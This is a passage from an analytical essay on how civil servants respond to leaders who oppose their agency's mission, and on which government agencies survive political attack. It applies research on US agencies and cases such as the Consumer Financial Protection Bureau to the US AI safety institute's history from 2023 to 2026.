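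Golden found much more compliance than resistance. Many officials told her that, because they were unelected, they should follow an elected president's appointees. But the appointees also kept them out of decisions and could demote or transfer them, and she concluded that this influenced their behavior more than anything else.

Raymond Peck, Reagan's first head of NHTSA, cancelled a rule that required air bags or automatic seat belts in new cars. About a dozen career officials had lobbied him against it, each acting alone. On the Sunday he made the decision, several senior staff argued angrily with him, and one told him he was completely wrong. They stopped objecting once he had decided. The Supreme Court later overturned the cancellation as "arbitrary and capricious". Officials told Golden that if Peck had let them write the order, they would have justified it well enough to survive in court.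 They were willing to use their expertise to support a decision they disliked, much as Weber thought officials should.

Peck often avoided giving his staff a decision they could argue against. When they proposed requiring hooks for child seats, which would cost about a dollar a car, he kept asking for a hook that cost 97 cents. An engineer told Golden that Peck never said he didn't want the rule.

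Other things kept NHTSA's staff quiet. Many of them thought that Peck's predecessor had issued rules too hastily, so they didn't mind slowing down a little. Staff also feared layoffs, and the agency ended the Reagan years with almost 200 fewer full-time employees. They distrusted the Center for Auto Safety, the consumer group best placed to use a leak, because they thought its science was sloppy. In 1989, after Reagan had left office, 50 of them signed a joint letter of protest to the Center, which had criticised the agency's record on recalling defective cars under Reagan.

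The Civil Rights Division's lawyers argued and resigned more than officials at the other three agencies. Most were liberals, and arguing was part of their job. One persuaded his appointed supervisor to change a position before it became final, which gained federal prisoners a right to soap. Another prepared a case according to his own beliefs and lost a promotion over it, which makes him a clear example of commitment to the mission. But even these lawyers did their best to win the cases their leaders gave them, and Golden found no sabotage.

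Golden's interviewees were describing their own behavior, in some cases almost ten years later, and people tend to remember themselves as more dutiful than they were. She tried to correct for this by promising anonymity, asking them about their colleagues and checking accounts with outsiders. Some interviewees were frank enough to embarrass themselves, including one who admitted lying to Congress under oath to protect his boss.

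The way Golden chose her interviewees may also make officials look more compliant than they were. She interviewed only officials who had served during at least part of Reagan's presidency. That rule excluded most of the NHTSA officials who left over policy. They left between the election and the inauguration because of what they expected to happen, and Golden heard about them from colleagues.

### When enforcement moved the other way

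Golden's chapter on the EPA describes two periods. Anne Gorsuch, who ran the agency until 1983, distrusted its career staff and controlled them closely. William Ruckelshaus and then Lee Thomas consulted them. Senior officials complied in both periods, out of fear under Gorsuch and largely out of trust under her successors. Intimidation may gain a leader little if talking to staff gets the same obedience. However, Ruckelshaus and Thomas were less hostile to the agency's purpose, so their staff had less to object to.

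A few junior employees resisted strongly. Golden attributes the difference between junior and senior staff partly to promotion. The agency tended to promote moderates who were good at building agreement, while some of its most outspoken zealots remained in junior jobs. A researcher who spoke only to senior officials could miss most of the resistance.

In *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements* (1988), the political scientist B. Dan Wood analysed how vigorously the EPA enforced air-pollution law from 1977 to 1985. He used Box-Tiao models, which estimate whether a series of figures changed more after a known event, such as an inauguration or a budget cut, than its earlier pattern would predict. Enforcement fell for a time under Reagan, according to Wikisum's student notes on the article. But Wood concluded that elected leaders have limited influence over an agency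 with substantial resources and the zeal to use them, and that such an agency can even move its output in the opposite direction from the one they want.

Wood and Golden can both be right, because an agency's total output may not reflect how its senior officials behave. In an invented example, senior officials obey an order to halve the agency's 200 court cases a year, while regional inspectors increase their visits and warnings from 2,000 to 2,300. The total number of enforcement actions then rises from 2,200 to 2,400. The inspectors need not be defying anyone, since air-pollution law remained in force and required the agency to act.

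The period Wood studied also includes Ruckelshaus's return in 1983. Ruckelshaus had made his name as the EPA's first head by suing polluters. Any rise in enforcement after he came back may therefore partly reflect staff obeying him rather than defying the president, and enforcement counts can't distinguish the two. Golden notes that Wood, in later work with Richard Waterman, found that appointing Gorsuch did move policy the way Reagan wanted, so Wood's article doesn't show that the EPA was generally beyond presidential control.

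### Who leaves after an election

An official who dislikes the new leadership can also resign. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) uses the personnel records of about 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011 to examine whether more people leave after a presidential election. It excludes political appointees and the defence departments. The figures here come from the paper's 2019 revision; the journal version appeared in 2021.

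Bolton and colleagues estimated that 9.3% of career members of the Senior Executive Service left in a new president's first year, compared with 7.7% in other years. The difference is about 110 extra departures from a group of 7,000. Officials in the three grades just below were 0.4 percentage points less likely to leave in a new president's first year. The drop was 1.1 points in the highest of those grades, and Bolton and colleagues suspect that these officials stayed to compete for the jobs their superiors had vacated.

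Senior executives were more likely to leave agencies whose missions did not fit the president's politics, such as a liberal agency under a Republican, than agencies whose missions did. The difference averaged about half a percentage point a year. It was largest in the president's third year, at 1.7 points, and had reversed by the second term. By then the executives most opposed to the president may have left, or those who stayed may have won the appointees' trust.

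These effects add up over three years:

| Senior executives' circumstances | Share leaving within three years |
|---|---|
| No change of president, no mismatch, agency a high priority for the president | 19.8% |
| Same, but one of the years is a new president's first | 21.2% |
| Same, and the agency's mission conflicts with his politics | 24.0% |
| Same, and the agency is a low priority | 25.9% |

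Even in the worst case, therefore, about three-quarters of senior executives were still in government three years later.

Bolton and colleagues explain the difference between ranks with a model of what an official gains from her job:

u = λw − (1 − λ)(x − p)², where p = αx + (1 − α)a

The official's pay and benefits are w, the policy she wants is x, the policy her leaders want is a, and the policy the agency ends up with is p. The parameter α is her influence over policy, and λ is the weight she gives to pay. Substituting for p, the gap between the policy she wants and the policy she gets, x − p, equals (1 − α)(x − a).

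Suppose her leaders' position is 2 units from hers. If α is 0.5, the gap between the policy and her position is 1, and its square is 1. If she has no influence, the gap is 2, and its square is 4. If she resigned but still cared about the policy, she would have no influence over it, so her loss would rise from 1 to 4 (before weighting by 1 − λ), unless her replacement shared her views. Her influence therefore gives her a reason to stay, but she loses that reason if new leaders shut her out. Junior officials have little influence to lose, which may be why elections hardly affect how often they leave.

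On these assumptions, an official who keeps her influence has more reason to stay the more she disagrees with her leaders. If their position is 4 units from hers, leaving would raise her loss from 4 to 16. One American diplomat who resigned when President Trump withdrew from the Paris climate agreement seems to have recognized this, since he publicly urged his colleagues to stay and improve things a little from the inside.

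The records don't show why officials left or what they believed. Experts rated the politics of each agency, not of each employee, so a conservative at the EPA counts as mismatched under a Republican president. An official who moved to another federal agency to protect her work counts as having stayed.

### Staying and doing less

In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify employees' politics. The proportion of Democrats among political appointees was 49 percentage points higher under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones, but it barely changed among career civil servants. The study found no meaningful general rise in departures around changes of president, though departures of senior executives rose in the last quarter of the Obama administration. Employees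 from the party opposing the president were not paid noticeably less or transferred out of Washington more often.

The researchers then looked at how well people worked under a president they had not supported. They chose procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government and supervise the contracts, because these officers do similar work across many agencies and their results are measurable. The sample covered more than 15,000 officers and about 1.08 million contracts. Many officers kept their jobs when the president changed, so the researchers could compare the same officer's work under a president of her own party and under one from the other party.

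The average contract cost 18.6% more than its initial value. Overruns were about 1.1 percentage points smaller when the officer belonged to the president's party, so political mismatch cost the government about $11,000 on a $1 million contract. The effect was 1.8 points for contracts above $25,000, which require more supervision, and too small to distinguish from zero for cheaper ones. It was about the same size around the Bush-Obama and Obama-Trump transitions. Complex contracts were also more likely to run late.

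Lower morale explains this pattern better than sabotage, though sabotage could also produce it. The effect is small, and the officers' workloads and types of contract changed little with the party in power. In a separate, repeated survey, federal staff also reported working harder and identifying more with their organisation's mission when their own party held the White House.

Weaker effort of this kind shows that officials care which government they serve, but not that they are committed to their agency's mission. An officer who checks fewer invoices sacrifices nothing, and her agency's mission suffers. Party is also only a rough guide to what officials think of a mission. A Republican at the EPA may be devoted to clean air, and a procurement officer of either party may have no strong views about what her agency buys.

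### Reported intentions and accusations

Jaime Kucinskas and Yvonne Zylan interviewed federal civil servants during the first Trump administration, asking how they reasoned about leaders they distrusted. In *Walking the Moral Tightrope* (2023), they describe officials with conflicting loyalties who were often more cautious than defiant, similar to what Golden heard thirty years earlier.

*Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (2022), by Christian Schuster and colleagues, links public service motivation to a greater willingness to resist leaders who act against the public interest. João Guedes-Neto and Guy Peters used an experiment in Brazil to study whether officials would work, shirk or sabotage as their government undermined democracy. What officials say in such studies is weaker evidence than a resignation, because an official risks nothing by telling a researcher that she would resist.

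Bad treatment can also silence staff who might otherwise object. Joana Story, Gabriela Lotta and Gustavo Tavares, in *(Mis)Led by an Outsider* (2023), link abusive supervision in politicised Brazilian agencies to disengagement and silence. Golden would probably classify much of this behaviour as neglect. A leader may mistake this silence for support and not realise that his staff have stopped telling him what they know.

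Political appointees describe more resistance than career officials do. In the America First Policy Institute's *Tales from the swamp*, Trump appointees said that career staff at the Department of Education wrote unusable drafts of rules they disliked, so appointees had to write most of the rules themselves. They also said that lawyers in the Civil Rights Division refused to prosecute cases they disagreed with. The institute supports Trump's policies, and it relied on appointees with an interest in blaming their staff. Drafts may also have been unusable because the staff had never written that kind of rule. But career officials have reasons to keep quiet about sabotage, so its true extent probably lies between the two groups' accounts.

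### Mass departures and open dissent since 2025

Federal employees left the government at a much higher rate in 2025 than in the years Bolton and colleagues studied. That November, Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, said that about 317,000 employees had left during the year and 68,000 had joined. The departures amount to roughly one in eight civilian employees, compared with an average of 6.2% a year in the study, which covers fewer agencies.

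Researchers can learn little from these departures about what the people who left believed. About 150,000 employees accepted an offer to resign but stay on the payroll for several months, and others lost their jobs or retired. Someone who took the offer may have objected to the new policies, feared dismissal or wanted the money. The government also cancelled its main annual survey of federal staff in 2025, so researchers can't easily compare the morale of those who stayed with staff morale in earlier years.

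The EPA provided a clearer case. In the summer of 2025, more than 170 of its employees signed their names to a public "declaration of dissent" accusing the agency's leaders of abandoning its mission. Within days the agency had placed 139 employees on leave, the Associated Press reported. The signers accepted a serious risk to defend the agency's original purpose, and they acted jointly, which NHTSA's staff never did against Peck. The named signers made up just over 1% of the EPA's workforce. About 100 more people signed anonymously, but nobody knows how many others stayed silent out of fear.

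The studies with measured or documented behavior compare as follows:

| Study and setting | Response measured | Size | What it says about committed staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden: four US agencies under Reagan | All four responses, from interviews | 70 officials; mostly compliance, no sabotage reported at the Civil Rights Division | Many argue before a decision and then carry it out |
| Wood: EPA clean-air enforcement, 1977–1985 | The agency's output | Output could move against the president's wishes | Zealous staff with ample resources can limit a president's control |
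| Bolton and colleagues: US civilian agencies, 1988–2011 | Exit | 1.6 points more senior executives leave in a president's first year | Some senior staff leave, but most stay |
| Spenkuch and colleagues: US procurement officers, 1997–2019 | Effort, judged by cost overruns | About 1% of a contract's initial value | Staff who disagree may work less well without resisting |

### From large agencies to small teams

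Golden's comparison of engineers and lawyers at NHTSA is the most useful guide to how outside job offers might affect staff at the AI institutes. NHTSA's engineers had few other jobs to go to during deregulation, because car makers were hiring fewer safety engineers and few universities did car safety research. Its lawyers had better prospects and several left, though mainly because there was too little interesting work. AI testers' job prospects are more like the lawyers', so they may leave sooner than the senior executives in Bolton and colleagues' data. A shortage of interesting work could also lead them to leave, even if they don't disagree with their leaders.

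Outsiders would have trouble detecting an effect as small as the one Bolton and colleagues found. In an organization of 100 people where an average of 8% leave each year, chance alone would often make the number of leavers vary between about 5 and 11, so an extra 1.6 departures would not stand out.

Staff at a small AI safety institute are probably less likely to wait for promotion than mid-level officials in a large department, because the institute has fewer senior jobs. Some of its staff would also reach the end of their contracts before a senior job opened.

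Quiet resistance, which may have sustained the EPA's enforcement, would also be harder at a new AI safety institute. The EPA had about 10,000 employees, regional offices across the country and statutes that required them to act. At an institute with one testing team and no statute, the director can ask about every test but may not understand the answers. A tester who designs the questions for a biological test has more room to resist than an inspector whose manager can count inspections, at least until the institute hires someone who can check the tester's work.

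Testers recruited from companies and universities may feel less of the duty to obey that Golden's officials described, and may argue more like the civil rights lawyers than like the highway engineers. It is uncertain whether they would also obey as readily once the argument was over, because none of these studies looked at people who had recently joined from outside government.

Spenkuch and colleagues' result could apply more strongly to AI testing than to routine purchasing. The loss of performance was concentrated in larger contracts, where an officer's judgement matters more, and designing a good test for a new AI model takes a lot of judgement. A tester who joined for one purpose may also mind losing it more than a procurement officer minds a change of president. However, she might keep working hard out of professional pride. No study has measured which effect is stronger in such technical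 staff.

In Bolton and colleagues' data, mismatch with the president had its largest effect on senior executives' departures in the president's third year. If testers behave similarly, the American institute could lose more people over its changed mandate in 2027 than it had lost by the end of 2026.

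## Whether age and legal protection help a body survive

The EPA was only ten years old when Reagan took office, but its size and statutes already made it hard to redirect. A three-year-old AI institute may therefore be weak less because of its age than because it lacks a statute, money and allies. A legislature that wanted to protect it could give it a statute and a bigger budget within a year.

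### How often agencies close

Kaufman (1976) noted in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* that people often claim government agencies hardly ever die. He compared the organisations inside American executive departments in 1923 with those of 1973 and found that 27 of the original organisations had gone, which was about 15%, or roughly 0.3% a year.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman's method missed many closures, because an office that opened in 1930 and closed in 1940 would appear on neither of Kaufman's two lists. Lewis instead followed 426 agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of them had closed by 1997. He gives this as 62%, but it works out at 59%, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of how often organisations die and found the highest average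 rates in the American federal government, not in businesses as expected.

The figures depend on what counts as a death. Lewis counted an agency as dead if it lost all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed, so a new name alone didn't count. By his rule, the US institute would still be alive. But it might not have been in his data, because he left out research bodies and offices too small for the government's official directory.

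We also learn little about staff from his data. In 1995 Congress closed both the Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service. More than 1,200 Bureau of Mines employees lost their jobs within three months, while most of the Biological Service's staff moved to the US Geological Survey and took their work with them. Each closure counts as one death in his data, although a committed biologist, unlike a committed mining engineer, could have carried on with the same research.

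### How the risk changes with age

Carpenter and Lewis used 398 agencies from the same data to test whether agencies become less likely to be closed as they age. They imagine a politician who creates an agency without knowing whether it will be competent or do what she wants. She learns from rare, visible events such as a scandal or a failed programme. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so she waits until its record is bad enough.

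A simplified version with invented figures shows what follows. Suppose she starts out expecting one serious failure every five years, and gives that expectation as much weight as five years of experience. After t years and n failures, she estimates the agency's failure rate at

(1 + n) / (5 + t)

and she closes the agency if this reaches 0.5 a year. An agency that fails once a year gets to 3/7, or 0.43, after two years and 4/8, or 0.5, after three, so she closes it then. One that fails every five years stays at about 0.2 and survives indefinitely. Few agencies close at the very start, because none has had time to build up a bad record. The worst ones then close, and those that remain have records good enough to withstand a single scandal. The risk therefore rises to a peak and falls.

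To test this, Carpenter and Lewis fitted the log-logistic formula used earlier for the honeymoon account. Their estimate of the shape parameter p is about 1.35 (they report its inverse, 0.74). This lies between 1, where the risk falls from the start, and the 2 used in the honeymoon example. If half of agencies close by age 12, the median lifetime in their data, p = 1.35 implies these rough annual risks:

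| Age of agency | Risk of closing that year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 5 or 6 | just over 6% |
| 12 | 5.5% |
| 23 | 4% |

A three-year-old body is therefore close to the most dangerous age, but the curve is fairly flat.

It is less clear when the risk peaks, or even whether it rises at first. Carpenter and Lewis put the peak at five years in their abstract and at 12 in their conclusion. When they estimated each year separately, without assuming a curve, the risk was highest in years two and five. The difference between years one and five was only just significant at the 10% level, which means chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

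*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) studied 63 federal bodies that the Roosevelt administration set up between 1933 and 1936. Of these, 19 lasted five years or less, about 34 in all had gone within 12 years, and 16 were still operating in 2007. The risk of a body ending was therefore about 7% a year for the first five years, 6% for the next seven and 1% after that. The bodies were clearly safer after their first decade or so, but the totals can't show whether the first year was safer than the third.

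Of the New Deal bodies that closed, 83% did so while Democrats held both the presidency and Congress, so they didn't usually close because their opponents had come to power. Some had finished their work. Those set up for emergency relief lasted eight years on average, compared with 31 for the rest.

The evidence from government agencies therefore favours the honeymoon account, in which an agency's risk of being abolished rises and then falls, over the view that the risk falls from the first day. However, it supports the fall much better than the initial rise, and Lewis's own 2002 tests of how the risk changes with age were inconclusive.

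### Law, money and allies

Lewis used a Cox model, which leaves the effect of age open and estimates how much other circumstances multiply the risk:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the basic risk at age t, and each x is 1 if a circumstance applies and 0 if it doesn't. Lewis estimated b at −0.73 for an agency that Congress created by statute, 0.52 when the president comes from a different party than the one in office at its founding, and 0.67 when one party holds both the presidency and Congress. Since exp(−0.73) is 0.48, a statute roughly halves the risk. The three estimates combine as follows, with 1 as the risk in the most favourable circumstances without a statute:

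| Circumstances | No statute | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| President from the founding party, divided government | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| President from the other party, divided government | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| President from the other party, whose party also controls Congress | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The US institute has been in the highest-risk position in this table since January 2025. The risk more than triples from the top of a column to the bottom, whereas on Carpenter and Lewis's curve an agency at the most dangerous age is only about 40% more likely to close than a one-year-old agency. An institute's age therefore seems to matter less than who is in power and whether it has a statute.

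Even among agencies without a statute, the risk of termination varies. Carpenter and Lewis estimate that agencies created by a department's order faced about two-thirds of the risk of those created by a president's executive order, while agencies created by statute faced about a third.

Some of the apparent benefit of a statute may come from political allies. Legislators are more likely to pass a law for an agency that many of them support, and they may then defend it for the same reason. The New Deal bodies offer a partial check because they all began under the same president and a friendly Congress. Those created by statute lasted 37 years on average and the others 23, but Boin and colleagues found no reliable difference after accounting for other features. With only 63 bodies, their estimate is compatible with a statute doing anything from halving the risk of termination to doubling it,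 so it doesn't rule out the effect Lewis found.

Some forms of protection took years to help. Bodies outside any larger organisation were at greater risk for their first five or six years and at less risk after that. Having a board or commission at the top also raised the risk at first, then lowered it after six or seven years. A new institute may therefore be safer inside an agency like NIST, at least at first.

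Boin and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for bodies that can adapt. But an institute can also adapt by giving up its purpose.

Money seems to matter less for formal survival than one might expect. Neither study found that agencies with their own line in the federal budget reliably lasted longer, and the size of an agency's first budget made no clear difference. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were safer when the government ran large deficits, they think because closing an agency costs money in the short run. However, they didn't count agencies that survived in name after losing most of their budget, a situation they considered rare.

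None of these studies measured allies directly. Carpenter and Lewis explain that this would have required tracking each agency's support among interest groups over more than 6,500 agency-years. Individual cases suggest that enemies can endanger even an old body. In 1953, President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which was over thirty years old. According to Lewis, its cotton price forecasts and a Mississippi survey that touched on race had angered members of Congress, and a powerful farmers' lobby opposed it. An AI institute whose tests embarrass powerful companies could make similar enemies.

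In *Foundations for the Future*, a paper on designing institutions to govern AI, Stix (2021) warns that institutions are difficult to change once governments have set them up. Lewis's data on American agencies give little support to this as a general rule, since more than half of the agencies closed. The warning may fit international bodies better, because several governments have to agree to any change.

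### Two bodies that legislatures abandoned

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed in September 1995, even though it was about 23 years old and established by statute. Congress had created it in 1972 to advise congressional committees on science and technology, and a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw it. After Republicans won both houses in 1994, the new leadership stopped its funding. The leaders presented this as a saving, but Carpenter and Lewis write that many Republicans resented the office for moving into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care.

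OTA's staff don't seem to have resisted the closure. They finished their remaining reports and put the office's publications on CD-ROM, which kept some of their work useful after the office had gone. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, made the main attempt to save the office. Congress has never repealed the 1972 Act, so the office still exists in law but has no staff or money.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up its Commission for Future Generations by law in 2001. The commissioner, a retired judge named Shlomo Shoham, gave opinions on how proposed laws would affect people not yet born. He could ask for information from ministries and for time to prepare an opinion, which in practice let him delay a bill. Critics in parliament complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. When Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not appoint a successor.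 The commission stopped operating, though the Knesset took several more years to repeal the law. Shoham kept defending the idea in print, but little is on record about what his few staff did.

In both cases the legislature that had written the law also wanted to get rid of the organisation. It didn't need to repeal anything, because the law gave nobody a practical way to make the legislature vote money or fill a post. A statute is more useful against a minister or president, because a court can order them to obey it. A statute would therefore protect a British institute less than an American one, since a British government normally controls the House of Commons and can change the law.

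### The same agency at six and at thirteen

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has come under attack twice, both times under President Trump, so the two episodes show the same organisation at different ages. Congress created it by statute in 2010, after the financial crisis, to protect people who use banks, lenders and similar firms. It opened in July 2011. Congress funded it through the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to protect it from annual budget fights.

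When the Bureau's first director resigned in November 2017, Trump made his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, its acting head. Mulvaney froze hiring, opened far fewer enforcement cases and placed political appointees alongside career managers. In January 2018 he requested no money from the Federal Reserve for the next quarter and ran the Bureau on its reserves.

The most prominent resistance came from the Bureau's leaders. Leandra English, the deputy director, sued, claiming that the law made her acting head, but she failed to win a court order and left in July 2018. Most staff stayed and complied. Seth Frotman, who handled complaints about student loans, resigned that August with a public letter accusing the leadership of abandoning borrowers, then founded a nonprofit to do similar work. This is fairly strong evidence of commitment to the mission, but from only one person. The Bureau survived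 and returned to vigorous enforcement under President Biden.

The second attack went much further. Russell Vought, who became acting director in February 2025, told staff to stop almost all work and closed the headquarters. The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents the Bureau's employees, and several consumer groups sued that month. Employees, some under pseudonyms, gave the court evidence about the administration's plans for the Bureau. In March Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the administration not to dismantle the Bureau while the case continued. In April the Bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees.

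An appeals panel ruled against the union in August 2025, but the appeals court upheld Jackson's order in June 2026. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) reports that the ruling stopped the administration from dismissing nearly two-thirds of the workforce. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* puts the planned cut at around half of the remaining staff, perhaps because it counts from a lower total. It also reports that the appeals court left the new layoff plan for the district judge to review first, so staff still didn't know whether they would keep their jobs.

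Vought also tried to cut off the Bureau's funding. In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the Bureau could draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits after interest costs. Since the Federal Reserve was making a loss, Vought concluded that there was no money to request. National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* reports that three federal judges rejected this reading between December 2025 and September 2026. The third, Ann Aiken in Oregon, held that "earnings" in the statute means revenue before expenses. She also held that the director has a duty to request the money, because under the statute the Federal Reserve "shall transfer" what he decides the Bureau reasonably needs.

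Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia brought the Oregon case. Aiken's ruling was the first to find that the refusal also violated the constitutional separation of powers, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026). By late October 2026 the Bureau still existed, but it was much smaller and had been through repeated litigation.

The Bureau's leaders went much further in attacking it when it was 13 than when it was six, which suggests that age did not protect it. Its staff also resisted more the second time, through the same union that had represented them the first time. They probably sued because they faced mass dismissal, which Mulvaney had not attempted, rather than because the Bureau was older.

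| Body and age when attacked | Legal basis | What leaders did | What staff did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 6 (2017–18) | Statute; money from the Federal Reserve | Froze hiring, cut enforcement, skipped a quarter's funding | Mostly complied; a few resigned, one with a public letter | Survived; later resumed its work |
| The same Bureau, 13 (from 2025) | The same statute | Stopped work, planned mass dismissals, refused to request money | Sued through their union and gave evidence | Still existed in October 2026, with fewer staff and less work |
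| Commission for Future Generations, 5 (2006) | Statute | Left the commissioner's post empty | Little on record | Stopped in 2006; later repeal |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 23 (1995) | Statute; annual funding from Congress | Ended its funding | Finished and preserved their reports | Closed; law never repealed |

### Whether a statute protects the work

In all of these episodes, the law stayed in place but at least some of the work stopped. The Bureau's statute has so far prevented its leaders from closing it. But they have dropped many of its lawsuits, and in April 2025 they planned to halve its inspections of financial firms and focus less on student loans and medical debt. In June 2025 Cara Petersen, its acting head of enforcement, resigned and told colleagues that the leadership did not intend to enforce the law in any meaningful way.

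American courts protect an agency's existence better than its work. The Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that a court can make an agency take a specific action that the law requires, but can't generally order it to do its job well. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume that they may not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law in a particular case. A judge can therefore order the Bureau to keep running a complaints service that its statute requires, but will rarely tell it which bank to investigate.

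The wording of a law would matter just as much for an AI institute. A law that the institute "may evaluate advanced models" would let a director lawfully evaluate none. A law that it "shall test" every model of a certain kind and report to Congress within 60 days would make a missed report a specific failure that a court could correct. The director could still choose easy tests, and a statute that listed the tests to prevent this would soon be out of date.

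Legal protection also depends on somebody being able to sue. Courts normally hear only people or organisations harmed by the breach. The Bureau had several: employees who would lose their jobs, consumer groups that used its services, and states whose residents it protected. A small testing institute has few. Its testers could perhaps sue over their own dismissal, but they would struggle to show that cancelling a test had harmed them, so a statute would be of limited use to the institute without allies who could sue.

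A statute may not protect an institute's leaders either. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that a president could remove the Bureau's director only for good cause. In June 2026, according to Womenz Mag's *Supreme Court turns down fired NLRB member's appeal*, the Court recognised the president's broad authority to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Lewis's data end in 1997, when such protections were more secure, so the data may overstate how much an American statute would help today.

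### The limits of three cases

All three bodies had a statute, so comparing them can't show how they would have fared without one. Leaders also attacked all three. If a statute deters some leaders from attacking, the bodies it protects never become well-known examples, and a list of famous closures will make statutes look less useful than they are. Lewis's study is better evidence on this point because it includes agencies that nobody tried to close.

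The Bureau's two episodes don't isolate the effect of age, because much else changed between 2018 and 2025. By 2025, the Supreme Court had made the Bureau's director easier to remove, and the second Trump administration was cutting staff across the government. An agency that faced equally determined opponents both times might still be safer at thirteen years old than at six.

The cases are even weaker evidence about staff commitment. OTA's employees could hardly have stopped Congress from ending their funding, so their compliance doesn't show that they cared little about their work. The Bureau's employees resisted openly, but a successful lawsuit would save their salaries as well as the Bureau's mission. A better test would be whether they sued, or made some other sacrifice, when leaders cancelled their cases but didn't threaten their jobs.

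## The United States institute, 2023 to 2026

Since 2025, American leaders have changed the US institute's name, its directors and the audience for its reports, mostly without threatening the testers' jobs. The institute is therefore close to the case that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau couldn't offer, in which leaders interfere with the work but leave salaries alone. However, nearly all the events on the public record are leaders' actions, so they reveal little about how staff responded.

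| Date | Event | Whose act |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | NIST employees object to Paul Christiano's expected appointment | Staff, but of the parent agency |
| February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, leaves | A leader; reason unknown |
| February 2025 | Officials plan to dismiss NIST's newest employees | Leaders |
| March 2025 | NIST drops "AI safety" from an agreement with outside partners | Probably leaders; author unknown |
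| June 2025 | First renaming | Leaders |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns loses the director's job to Chris Fall | Leaders |
| June 2026 | White House officials order a halt to public reports | Leaders; who told the press is unknown |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns | A leader; reason unknown |
| By October 2026 | Second renaming | Leaders |
| October 2026 | White House plans to take over three senior officials | Leaders; the three officials' wishes unknown |
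| By November 2026 | An unknown number of people have left | Unknown |

### Before the first renaming

The protest against Christiano came before the institute had many staff of its own. VentureBeat's sources said some NIST employees had threatened to resign, though it is unclear whether anyone did. Their leaders appointed him anyway. When the Commerce Department introduced the institute's leadership team, a White House official praised the government for bringing in experts from civil society, technology companies and science, the kind of recruitment some NIST scientists had objected to.

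Kelly had been an economic adviser in President Biden's White House, according to NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly*. During her year as director, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. She left on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after President Trump took office. In her farewell post, which Dastin quoted for Reuters, she wrote that the institute's mission "remains vital". Having come from Biden's White House, she probably expected to leave, so her departure reveals little about her commitment. She later joined Anthropic to work on socially beneficial uses of AI, which is rather different from testing models for the government.

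Two weeks after she left, the press reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. According to Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, the plan covered probationary employees, who made up most of the institute's staff. Many of those with the weakest job protection had therefore joined to carry out the institute's founding purpose.

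It is less clear that officials chose them for that reason. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) described the institute as a target and linked the plan to a speech in which Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The administration had also left the institute's staff out of its delegation to the Paris summit where Vance spoke. But *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports 497 planned cuts in total, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff in two parts of a programme to support computer-chip manufacturing. A plan that broad looks aimed more at recent recruits than at AI testers.

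These reports describe a plan and don't establish how many testers lost their jobs. The institute was still running demanding tests in 2026, so the cuts can't have eliminated all its staff. How the testers responded to the threat is also unknown.

In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners a revised cooperation agreement. The revision dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of partners and included a request to help reduce "ideological bias". The change probably came from leaders, because it matched the new administration's language, but a career official may have written the text, either on instruction or to protect the partnership by removing words that would annoy the White House.

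The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's scientists and its work on AI at his confirmation hearing. In June 2025 he renamed the institute, complaining of "censorship and regulations" and promising that its standards, which had always been voluntary, would no longer limit innovators. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the new tasks, which still included testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, as well as looking for hidden access points and malicious behaviour in foreign models. The list does not include loss of human control over AI. Testers who cared most about that risk had more reason to worry than those who cared most about biological weapons, who could carry on much as before.

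### What the testers went on doing

According to press accounts, the institute had done more than 40 evaluations by spring 2026. It published only a few of them, so the public could not see most of the staff's work even before the June 2026 order.

The published reports had also changed subject. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. In his letter about the halt, Senator Ted Budd cited two reports, both on the Chinese company DeepSeek (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The institute published the first, on security weaknesses and other shortcomings in DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, and the second, on the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026.

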